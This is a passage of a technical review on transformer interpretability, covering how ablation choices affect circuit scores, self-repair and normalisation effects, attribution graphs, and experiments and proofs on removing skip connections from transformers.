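The 87% came from replacing heads, but Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit by cutting the connections outside it, the scores rose substantially. When they used averages as replacements and left only the positions specified by the circuit intact, the median score was well over 100%. The omitted connections must therefore, on balance, reduce the correct name's lead in the full model.

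Other choices also changed the result:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace heads with values from a three-name sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
| Average the percentages for individual sentences | Higher |

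The last row reflects the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit's lead is then 75% of the model's on the first sentence and 200% on the second, which averages to 137.5%, but its average lead is only 89% of the model's. The measured scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model's average lead much better than it matches the model's lead on individual sentences.

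Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they used averages as replacements, removing all the information left the model at chance, about 33% accuracy. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete, the circuit scored 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport and the inserted values favoured the wrong answer. This score does not refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, because they wanted to locate the recall step, not to reproduce the whole behaviour.

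The choice between zeros and resampled values can change which connections belong in a circuit. In a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues compiled from a known program, one connection carries only token positions. These are the same for every input, like the "=" vector in the modular addition model, so zeroing the connection breaks the model and resampling it changes nothing. Three automatic search methods that ablate by resampling had failed to recover the "correct" circuit, which included this connection. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues redefined it using resampling.

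Mean ablation leaves constants in the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* equates these constants with fixed biases. In the indirect object identification task, they depend on the sentence template and position, so they still carry grammatical information.

### How much later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time with values from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

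Removing the attention layer with index 18, for example, made the one with index 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backup behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate two ways a later component can respond to an earlier one with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the earlier component's contribution, carried by the skip connection, and $f$ is the later component's response. In the first case, $f = -x$, so the later component erases the contribution and $y$ is always zero. In the second, $f$ is zero when $x$ is present and supplies the missing value when $x$ is removed. Removing $x$ doesn't change $y$ in either case, but only in the second does the later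 component replace the earlier one's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effect. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Therefore, no fixed correction factor can convert a measured drop into a direct effect.

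Within MLPs, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect and did so less after the head was removed, as in the example with two heads above. Different neurons contributed to the repair on different prompts, so removing one fixed set of neurons would not eliminate it.

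### Normalisation can hide a missing head

Part of the repair requires no response from a later head or MLP. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect, Rushing and Nanda's formula is

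$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head would leave 14.5. If the divisor also shrinks by 2%, the logit becomes 14.5 / 0.98, or about 14.8, and the measured drop is only 0.2. If the divisor shrinks by 3.3%, the drop disappears, even though no other component has changed its output.

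In several Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only normalisation comes after a head in the last block. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair after ablating such heads. For one in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the normalisation divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

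Across many layers, normalisation offset roughly 30% of the loss of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme percentages before averaging. They recommend freezing the normalisation divisor, patching specific routes instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the divisor isolates the head's contribution, but the result no longer predicts what the model would do without the head.

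### Layers that correct each other in normal use

Layers can oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of whole blocks on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the updates of neighbouring blocks typically had a cosine similarity of −0.15 to −0.3. If two updates have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one. Updates of blocks further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other.

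One experiment changed the size of the earlier block's update in the later block's input to test whether the later block responds to it. The later block's opposition grew almost in proportion to the update. With the update removed completely, the later block sometimes wrote in the same direction, as though to replace it. In a matrix approximation of the later block's response, the values along the earlier update's strongest directions clustered around −1, which cancels a signal exactly, and around 0.5, which strengthens it.

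Reading the residual stream at a single layer can mislead, because the next block may remove part of what the researcher finds there. When a block is ablated, the next block no longer has that block's output to correct, so the measured effect can be smaller than the ablated block's own contribution.

The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit. Skip connections alone don't produce it, because it develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one block proposes several features and the next uses context to reject the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

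### Patching and ablation can disagree without repair

A component can look essential in a patching experiment and dispensable in an ablation even when nothing compensates for its loss. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which several components add to the residual stream independently and a linear score determines the answer. Patching a component from input A into input B changes the score by the difference between its contributions on A and B, while removing it on B changes the score by its contribution on B alone, so the size of one change doesn't limit the size of the other.

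For example, let the score be 0.5 plus the contributions of two components. On input A each contributes 1, and on input B each contributes −1. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one "no":

| Experiment | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Patch one component from A into B | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove one component | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Patching either component changes the answer on B, but removing either one alone doesn't change the answer on either input. The model's dependence on them shows only when both are removed, and it then answers "yes" to everything. Khemais calls this conditional collapse. If the removed contributions are equal and opposite on the two inputs, and nothing that remains distinguishes the inputs, both get the midpoint of their original scores. The error is then predictable and always affects the same input.

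Removing a head from a real transformer also changes the input to the next MLP, an effect the simplified model leaves out. Khemais derived a formula for this interaction and tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 39 ablations, the simplified model's predictions were less accurate when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A threshold that cleanly separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed on the other 25, so the theory provides no simple cutoff for when the interaction is safe to ignore.

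Activation patching can also overstate the importance of a component that only passes a signal on. To address this, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, transfer a component's weights instead of its activations from a model trained to follow instructions into the pretrained base model. They then check whether the internal signal for following an instruction appears. Their results suggest that the signal originates in early components and that middle-layer heads collect and route it.

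### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace connections between features instead of heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues replaced a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later layers. They then fixed the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values recorded for a single prompt. This makes all interactions between features linear, according to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method.

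The nonlinear steps are inside the features, which are the nodes of the graph. Everything between two features is either a skip connection or a head with fixed attention, so their effects can be added into one number. If one feature affects another with a strength of 0.5 through the skip connection and −0.3 through a head, the graph shows a single connection of 0.2 and doesn't show the skip connection's share separately.

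The word "direct" therefore covers different routes in different studies:

| Method | Routes that count as direct |
|---|---|
| Multiplying an update by the unembedding | Skip connections |
| Patching a connection, with MLPs as components | Skip connections |
| Path patching in the indirect object study | Skip connections and MLPs |
| Attribution graphs | Skip connections and heads with fixed attention |

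An attribution graph that holds attention fixed doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. In the indirect object circuit, the steering heads work by changing the name movers' attention. The graph could show a name being copied from "Mary" to the output, but not the mechanism that selected "Mary" over "John". Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, another summary of the method, lists this as a limitation. It also reports that only about 25% of prompts yielded a satisfying explanation.

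The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input token on every other feature and on the output logits. Error nodes therefore have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what caused them. Including them makes the graph match the model's output on its prompt even if the transcoder is poor, so the match isn't evidence that the features explain the output. If a large share of the influence comes from error nodes, much of the computation remains unexplained.

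Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions by changing a feature and running the model. The *circuit-tracer* tools, which Anthropic has released as open source, support such tests. At least some of these runs should let the attention weights change, because a test that holds them fixed can confirm the graph's arithmetic but can't reveal an effect that works by redirecting attention.

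Cross-layer features may help capture the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found. A feature that writes to several layers can include both a signal and its later cancellation, whereas a single-layer method would show only the signal. This argument is based on the design of cross-layer features, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test it on attribution graphs.

### What a circuit claim has to specify

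Barez and colleagues point to recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. For a circuit, that requires more than a list of components and a percentage. The description has to make clear what still flows through the stream during the test:

| Detail to report | In the indirect object study |
|---|---|
| What the test replaces | All heads outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where it doesn't use them |
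| The replacement values | Averages over three-name sentences, by template and position |
| What remains free to respond | MLPs, normalisation and the circuit's heads at the positions it specifies |
| Which routes stay open | All skip connections, and all connections among the remaining heads |
| How the score is calculated | Average lead of the circuit divided by that of the model |

With these details, another researcher can check the claim that "the circuit recovers 87%". Replacing heads in this way, while the MLPs and normalisation run normally, lowers the average lead from 3.56 to 3.10. The experiment doesn't test the connections drawn between the 26 heads, because it leaves all connections between them open. Testing the drawn connections requires cutting those that aren't drawn, and when Miller and colleagues did this, they found a median well over 100%.

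A small drop in performance after removing a component is not enough to show that the component is unimportant. The researcher should also report its direct effect with the normalization divisor frozen, and remove it together with the components most likely to take over its function. To test a claim about a skip connection, the researcher should cut the connections it carries both separately and together, since two of them may carry the same information.

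## Text quality when skip connections are removed

Circuit experiments remove heads, MLPs or the connections between them, and leave the skip connections intact. The opposite experiment removes the skip connections and keeps every attention layer and MLP. Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from models trained without skip connections from the start, rather than from models that had them removed after training.

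### Switching skips off in a trained model

Nobody seems to have published the perplexity of a trained language model with its skip connections switched off, or sample text from one. The nearest evidence is the collapse that Dong and colleagues observed in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. A text generator in that state would make almost the same prediction after every word. At best, it would predict tokens by their overall frequency, but it would probably do worse because it was never trained to fall back on those frequencies.

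The measurement would be easy to make. *Hopscotch* (2025) adds four adjustable factors to each block of a trained model:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = b_{\text{att}}\,\text{Attn}(N(x)) + s_{\text{att}}\,x$$

$$x^{\text{out}} = b_{\text{mlp}}\,\text{MLP}(N(x^{\text{mid}})) + s_{\text{mlp}}\,x^{\text{mid}}$$

When all four factors are 1, the block is unchanged. Setting a $b$ to zero removes a sublayer, and setting an $s$ to zero removes a skip. The method removes attention layers, then freezes all weights and trains the factors to limit the damage. Setting one $s$ to zero at a time and recording the loss would show how much the model depends on each skip, without any training.

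Researchers usually remove layers rather than skip connections. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from GPT-2 Medium, which had a perplexity of 19.19 on Wikipedia text. Removing any one of three layers raised the perplexity to between 20.17 and 20.43, and removing all three raised it to 23.46. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that models tolerate such losses partly because skip connections let training spread computation across many shallow paths. A model's tolerance for losing layers is therefore no reason to expect it to tolerate losing skip connections.

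### Why a correction cannot replace the stream

During training, the skip carries a layer's input $x$ forward, so the layer only has to learn the difference between $x$ and what later layers need. Suppose $x$ is (10, 0) and the later layers need (10, 1). The layer learns to output (0, 1). Without the skip, the next layer receives only (0, 1), which normalisation stretches to roughly (0, 10), so the large first coordinate is lost and the small correction becomes ten times too big.

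Normalisation therefore restores the vector's length but not its direction. When an update is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the update points about 84 degrees away from their sum, which is what the next layer normally reads. The next layer then computes its own update from an input unlike those it was trained on, and this happens 24 times in a 12-block model.

An MLP with suitable weights might be able to output $x + f(x)$ by itself, but training with a skip does not push it to do so. Its output may even oppose $x$. Most updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B point against the residual stream, so without the skips, later layers would receive the negative of something they were trained to receive.

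Models can sometimes adapt if a component is removed gradually. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) disabled all the normalisation layers of GPT-2 small, one after another, during further training. The final model scored 29.5% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 30.0% for the original (guessing gives 25%). In a run that disabled many layers at once, the loss never fell below 3.1 afterwards. In the closest equivalent for skips, Hofmann and Mäder weakened all the skips together, and the experiment ended in collapse. Removing them one at a time might work better.

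### Training with one kind of skip missing

A model trained from scratch without skip connections can learn weights that suit their absence. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, trained small GPT-style models of two sizes with both kinds of skip, only one kind, or neither. The smaller model has 10 million parameters in six blocks and predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The larger one has 124 million parameters in 12 blocks, the same size as GPT-2 small, and predicts tokens of web text.

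| Skips in place | 10M, loss per character | 124M, loss per token | 124M, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.50 | 4.58 | 97 |
| Attention only | 1.58 | 6.04 | 419 |
| MLP only | 3.35 | 7.57 | 1,937 |
| Neither | 3.36 | 7.58 | 1,966 |

At both sizes, a model without the attention skip does hardly better than a model with no skips. Removing the MLP skip raises the small model's loss by only 5%, but it more than quadruples the larger model's perplexity. The MLP skip is therefore much less important than the attention skip, but the larger model still did not train well without it.

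Without the MLP skip, the larger model's loss also depended heavily on the random seed. It ranged from 5.66 to 6.51 across five runs, while the runs in the rows above and below varied by at most about 0.03. Even the highest of the five losses was more than 1 below that of every run without the attention skip. The losses near 7.6 are about the same as those of Hofmann and Mäder's collapsed networks, which suggests that these models also learned little more than how common each token is.

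### The failed reproduction and the optimiser

Babariya's first implementation produced different results. All three models with missing skips finished with losses near 3.35 at the small size and near 7.4 at the large one, so the two skips looked equally necessary. A second implementation produced a loss of 1.60 for the small model without its MLP skip. When Babariya repeated this on different hardware, three seeds gave 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13. A later sweep with stricter control of randomness averaged 1.580 over eight seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The cause of the failed reproduction is still unknown.

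The two implementations differed in several ways, and Babariya did not test the differences separately. The first measured validation loss on random samples and the second on a fixed set, but sampling noise seems unlikely to explain a gap of 1.75. The first also used a constant learning rate for the small model, whereas the second raised the rate gradually and then lowered it. The ordinary model reached almost the same loss in both, 1.48 and 1.50, so training choices that hardly affect an ordinary transformer may determine whether one without its MLP skip learns at all.

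The large model's absolute loss varied between runs. With both skip connections, it reached a loss of 3.26 in an early run and 4.58 in the controlled sweep, after the same number of steps. Babariya recommends comparing models only within one sweep. The configurations ranked in the same order in every sweep that used the second implementation.

In another experiment on a model without its MLP skip, Babariya multiplied every sublayer's output by a constant. The size of the constant barely affected the loss. The loss curves for constants from 0.25 to 4 differed by less than 0.002 at any step, because the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight's step to the typical size of its gradient and had compensated for the constant within about 200 steps. With a constant of 2 the loss fell to 1.54, which initially seemed to show that larger layer outputs could rescue the model. Babariya discarded the result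 and changed the initial weights instead.

### How much context the small model needs

Babariya limited how far back each attention layer could look, to find out what these layers contribute when the MLP skip is missing. When each position could attend only to itself, the small model's loss was 2.49. Allowing one previous character per layer reduced the loss to 1.57, since information can then travel up to six characters through the model's six layers. A window of four previous characters gave the lowest loss, 1.52, and a window of 64 gave 1.56. Replacing attention with a layer of the same size that can't move information between positions also gave 2.49.

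A model that sees only the current character reaches 2.49, so the models without an attention skip, at 3.35, did worse than they could have by using that character alone. Without that skip, the current character gets past an attention layer only if the layer copies it.

The window experiment doesn't explain why the two skips differ in importance, because every run kept the attention skip and lacked the MLP skip. A model with both skips would presumably also benefit from seeing the previous character. Babariya acknowledges that separating the two effects would require testing the same windows in the other configurations.

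This is one researcher's study of two small models, trained for 3,000 and 20,000 steps. Longer training might narrow the gaps, and the ranking could differ in larger models.

### Attention depends on its skip in image models too

*Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found the same asymmetry in image classifiers. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell by about 2% without the MLP skips and by about 22% without the attention skips. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the model without attention skips failed to train, and its loss began to diverge after 30 passes through the data.

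ConvMixer is a similar network that moves information between image patches by convolution instead of attention. Its accuracy changed by less than 0.2% without skip connections, so the problem seems to come from attention specifically, not from mixing positions in general.

Ji and colleagues explain this through the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any vector. When the ratio is large, a training step that suits one direction is far too big or too small for another. Without its softmax, an attention layer's output is

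$$X\, W_Q W_K^\top\, X^\top X\, W_V$$

The input $X$ appears three times in attention, so the upper bound on the output's condition number grows with the cube of the input's. An MLP without its nonlinear function contains $X$ only once, so its bound grows linearly. Ignoring the weights' contribution, an input with a condition number of 10 gives a bound of 1,000 for attention and 10 for the MLP. In a trained model, the attention output had a condition number near a million without the skip connection and near a thousand with it.

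The cubic formula is an upper bound, so it allows poor conditioning but doesn't prove it. The argument also depends on the assumption that the output's condition number indicates how well gradients behave, which Ji and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove. Rank collapse is a closely related explanation, since a matrix with nearly identical rows has a very large condition number.

Babariya cites similar findings for language models from He and Hofmann's *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023). Removing the attention skip without other changes made their models hard to train, while removing the MLP skip mainly slowed training.

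### Recipes that make skipless training work

The first successful recipe for deep transformers came from He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*. An unmodified 36-block language model without skips stalled at a training loss of about 7.5, even with normalisation. Their remedy was to control the attention weights at the start of training. Without MLPs, the similarity between tokens after $\ell$ layers depends on the product $A_\ell \cdots A_1$ of the attention matrices. They chose each matrix so that neighbouring factors cancel:

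$$A_\ell = L_\ell L_{\ell-1}^{-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad A_\ell \cdots A_1 = L_\ell L_0^{-1}$$

They could then choose $L_\ell$ directly, and the best choice made the similarity between two tokens fall exponentially with the distance between them. The tokens stayed distinct and the model trained, but it needed about five times as many steps as a standard transformer to reach the same loss. With skips added and the skip and layer weights balanced, the same design reached a perplexity of 24.0 on web text after 50,000 steps, compared with 24.7 for the standard transformer.

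He and Hofmann recovered the lost training speed in an 18-block transformer trained on computer code. They found that the value and output matrices were moving too far from their initial values, and restricting their updates restored most of the speed. Fixing both matrices at the identity worked even better and removed half of the attention layer's parameters. They could remove the remaining skips by also running attention and the MLP in parallel. The final design trained as fast per step as a standard transformer, processed data 16% faster and had 15% fewer parameters.

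However, their attention layer contains a skip in all but name. It replaces the attention matrix $A$ with $\alpha I + \beta A - \gamma C$, where $C$ is a constant matrix and the three factors are learned. With the value and output matrices fixed at the identity, the layer's output is

$$\alpha X + \beta A X - \gamma C X$$

and $\alpha X$ is a scaled copy of the layer's input. He and colleagues had already conceded that a simpler version of this formula, which they used as a baseline, isn't strictly skipless. An analyst who treated He and Hofmann's model as having no residual path would miss this term.

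*Cutting the Skip* avoids the extra term and changes only the initial weights. It initialises the value and output matrices so that their product preserves the relative lengths of all vectors. It starts the query and key matrices with an identity component, which encourages each token to attend to itself. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a 12-block image model trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser, and with SOAP, which also estimates the curvature of the loss.

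| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skips | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without skips, usual initial weights | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without skips, new initial weights | 78.1% | 80.8% |

Changing only the optimiser recovers 15.6 of the 18.9 percentage points that the skipless model loses with AdamW, so most of the loss comes from training that fails to find good weights rather than from what the architecture can represent. The skipless model's final lead of 0.5 points is small and could be due to chance, since the results do not include repeated runs.

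*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (Zhang and Martens, 2026) redesigned attention to use matrices that rotate the set of tokens and so can't make them more alike. Its image model, tested only on handwritten digits, had no skip connections or normalisation and matched a standard model on new images. The design can't generate text from left to right because every token has to attend to all the others.

### What skipless language models gain and lose

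In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 24-layer language models. They report that the earlier method worked poorly beyond about 12 layers. They used orthogonal initial weights, scaled the attention scores by depth and trained with KL-Shampoo, another optimiser that accounts for curvature.

Removing skip connections helps most when the model is compressed by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. If most activations lie between −1 and 1 but one reaches 127, 8-bit numbers that cover the whole range are about 1 apart, so nearly all the other activations round to −1, 0 or 1. A layer that mixes many coordinates averages such outliers away, but a skip connection adds each coordinate back unchanged, so an outlier can persist from layer to layer.

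The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The quantised models also store their weights with 8 bits.

| Bits per activation | Skips, AdamW | Skips, KL-Shampoo | No skips, KL-Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (not quantised) | 44.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| 12 | 37.8% | 45.3% | 43.3% |
| 8 | 36.9% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| 6 | 38.0% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

Guessing would average about 35%, so the drop from 45.2% to 43.5% removes roughly a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. With 8-bit activations, the skipless model keeps almost all of its advantage, while the better model with skips loses about half. At 12 bits, the model with skips is still ahead if it is trained with KL-Shampoo, so the optimiser alone solves the problem at this higher precision.

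The skipless model trained more slowly, at 1.70 steps per second compared with 4.77 for the ordinary model with AdamW, although it used about 10% less memory. The KL-Shampoo optimiser accounts for much of the difference in speed. With Muon, which needs less compute, the skipless model ran at 4.60 steps per second but finished with a higher loss.

Ji and colleagues deliberately used simple quantisation, which makes outliers as harmful as possible. Commercial methods often handle outliers separately, although the skipless model kept its advantage with one such method, SmoothQuant. The multiple-choice scores also don't measure how well these models write.

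### Do skips harm what a model learns?

Some researchers want to remove skips because they believe that skips make deep networks learn worse features. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, argue that each skip carries an echo of the early layers into the late ones, so the late layers keep fine details when they should be forming abstract concepts. They tested this by weakening the skips gradually with depth:

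$$x_{\ell+1} = \alpha_\ell\, x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad \alpha_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\,(1 - \alpha_{\min})$$

In the main experiment, $\alpha_{\min}$ was 0.6, so the last skips had 60% of their normal strength. The reductions multiply across the two sublayers in each of the 12 blocks, so the direct path shrinks the original input to about 0.2% of its size.

The model was a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. An encoder turns the visible parts into features, and a decoder reconstructs the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested the features by classifying ImageNet photographs in three ways:

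| Test of the encoder | Ordinary skips | Weakened skips |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the 20 most similar images | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Linear classifier trained on the features | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Whole encoder retrained | 83.6% | 82.9% |

Weakening the skip connections made similar images much easier to find, but the encoder did slightly worse when all its weights were retrained. Zhang and colleagues argue that retraining changes the features too much to test them fairly. The ordinary encoder may instead have learned the same information but stored it in a form that simple classifiers could not use.

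The design also adds long skip connections that carry details from early encoder layers to the decoder, so the last encoder layer no longer has to preserve them. On a smaller dataset of 100 classes, the linear classifier reached 83.6% accuracy with these connections and 61.5% without them, while the ordinary model reached 76.5%. Weakening the skips therefore helped only when the details had another route to the decoder.

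For image generation, Zhang and colleagues tested the long connections with and without weakened skips. They used FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. The original model scored 17.2. Adding long connections lowered the score to 16.5, and also weakening the skips lowered it to 11.8, so most of the improvement must come from weakening the skips. But weakening them too much made training unstable, at least in the autoencoders, where this happened with an $\alpha_{\min}$ of 0.4 or less.

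The harm also seems to depend on how the model learns. DINO, a method that trains a model to give matching features to different views of an image, reached 76.1% on the similar-images test with ordinary skips, so skips evidently don't prevent a network from learning abstract features. Zhang and colleagues suspect that weakening skips helps by concentrating the features in fewer dimensions, and they say the technique does not extend easily to contrastive training, which favors features that are spread out.

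*Cutting the Skip* nevertheless reported gains from removing all skips from a DINO model. With AdamW, the score for finding the main object in a photograph rose from 32.3 to 53.5 on one dataset, and a 9-layer skipless model did slightly better than an ordinary 12-layer one. The score for labelling every pixel rose from 56.3 to 62.3 on the same dataset but fell from 23.7 to 22.5 on another with more complex scenes. Combining features from several layers reversed the second result, which suggests that the skips had supplied useful detail from earlier layers.

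This evidence comes from images, and the case for text is weaker. A language model's last layer has to predict the exact next token, and there is no separate decoder that could receive the details by another route. The skipless language models also scored slightly lower than ordinary ones at full precision. That comparison is inconclusive because Ji and colleagues tested question answering, not feature quality, and they changed the initial weights and attention scaling as well as removing the skips.

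## Whether an MLP's weights can absorb its skip connection

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, proved that an MLP with different weights but the same width can almost never compute $x + \text{MLP}(x)$ by itself, and that the gated MLPs in most current language models never can. An analyst therefore generally can't move the skip into the weights of a same-width MLP without changing what the block computes, even though some networks without skip connections train about as well as ordinary ones.

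A single linear layer can absorb its skip connection, because $x + Wx = (I + W)x$. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) applied this to simplified image networks in which each skip goes around one convolutional layer. These networks can compute the same functions with or without skips, so the better results with skips must come from training. An MLP has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so there is no single matrix to add $I$ to.

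Let $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ be the matrices before and after the nonlinear function $\sigma$ (earlier sections wrote them as $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$). The stream has $d$ dimensions, and the MLP has $N$ neurons, usually $4d$, and no biases. The question is whether matrices $V_{\text{up}}$ and $V_{\text{down}}$ of the same shapes exist such that, for every $x$,

$$x + W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x) = V_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(V_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

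### Why gated MLPs cannot do it

A gated MLP computes two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z/2$ when $z$ is small. Both factors shrink in proportion to the input, so their product shrinks with its square. For a single neuron with all weights equal to 1:

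| Input | Neuron's output | Output as a share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.000050 | 0.5% |

The skip always passes on 100% of the input, and no combination of such neurons can do that near zero. To prove it, suppose that $F$ and $G$ are SwiGLU MLPs and that $x + F(x) = G(x)$ for every $x$. Replace $x$ by $\varepsilon x$ and divide by $\varepsilon$:

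$$x + \frac{F(\varepsilon x)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{G(\varepsilon x)}{\varepsilon}$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, $F(\varepsilon x)$ and $G(\varepsilon x)$ shrink like $\varepsilon^2$, so both fractions go to zero, leaving $x = 0$. The equation therefore fails for every nonzero $x$.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so a wider MLP can't absorb the skip either. It also works for any linear term $Mx$ with $M \neq 0$, so the MLP can't absorb even a skip weakened to $0.01x$. Mijoski and Karbevski treat GeGLU, which uses GELU as its gate, the same way. The argument is simpler for ReGLU and squared ReLU, because doubling the input exactly quadruples the MLP's output.

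In a stack of gated MLPs without biases, later blocks cannot make up for missing skips, however many blocks there are. Every block maps zero to zero, so the stack's Jacobian at zero is the product of the blocks' Jacobians there. A gated MLP's Jacobian at zero is the zero matrix, so a stack without skips has the Jacobian 0. A block with a skip has the Jacobian $I + 0 = I$, and a stack of them has $I \cdots I = I$. For small inputs, the output of three blocks without skips shrinks with the eighth power of the input, while three blocks with skips return the input almost unchanged. This result applies to stacks of MLPs with no attention layers between them.

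### Flipping the signs of ReLU and GELU neurons

MLPs with an ungated ReLU or GELU can sometimes absorb the skip. In one dimension,

$$x - \text{ReLU}(x) = -\text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Both sides are 0 when $x = 3$ and −2 when $x = -2$. The left side is a neuron with input weight 1, output weight −1 and a skip around it. The right side is a neuron without a skip whose weights differ only in the sign of the input weight.

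This works because ReLU and GELU both satisfy $\sigma(-z) = \sigma(z) - z$. Each is the sum of $z/2$ and a function that has the same value at $z$ and $-z$ (for ReLU, $|z|/2$). Flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights leaves that symmetrical part alone and turns $z/2$ into $-z/2$. If $S$ is the set of neurons with flipped signs, the new MLP computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x) - W_{\text{down}}[:,S]\,W_{\text{up}}[S,:]\,x$$

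where $W_{\text{up}}[S,:]$ holds the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ that belong to $S$, and $W_{\text{down}}[:,S]$ holds the matching columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. The extra term equals the skip exactly when

$$W_{\text{down}}[:,S]\,W_{\text{up}}[S,:] = -I$$

For ReLU, the condition means that whenever all the neurons in $S$ are active, together they write $-x$ and erase the whole input from the stream. Some trained neurons write the negative of what they read, but to meet the condition, a group of them would have to cancel every direction exactly. The group needs at least $d$ neurons, because the rank of the product of the two matrices can't exceed the number of neurons in $S$.

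Mijoski and Karbevski proved that sign flips are the only way to absorb the skip at equal width when $d$ is at least 2. They assume that every neuron has non-zero input and output weights, and that no two neurons' input weight vectors are multiples of each other. With ReLU, each of the original MLP's $N$ neurons puts a crease in the output along the hyperplane where the neuron's input crosses zero. The skip is linear and adds no crease, so the replacement MLP must have the same $N$ creases. It has only $N$ neurons, so each one's input weight vector must be a multiple of an original neuron's. The output weights can undo a positive factor, which leaves only the choice of sign.

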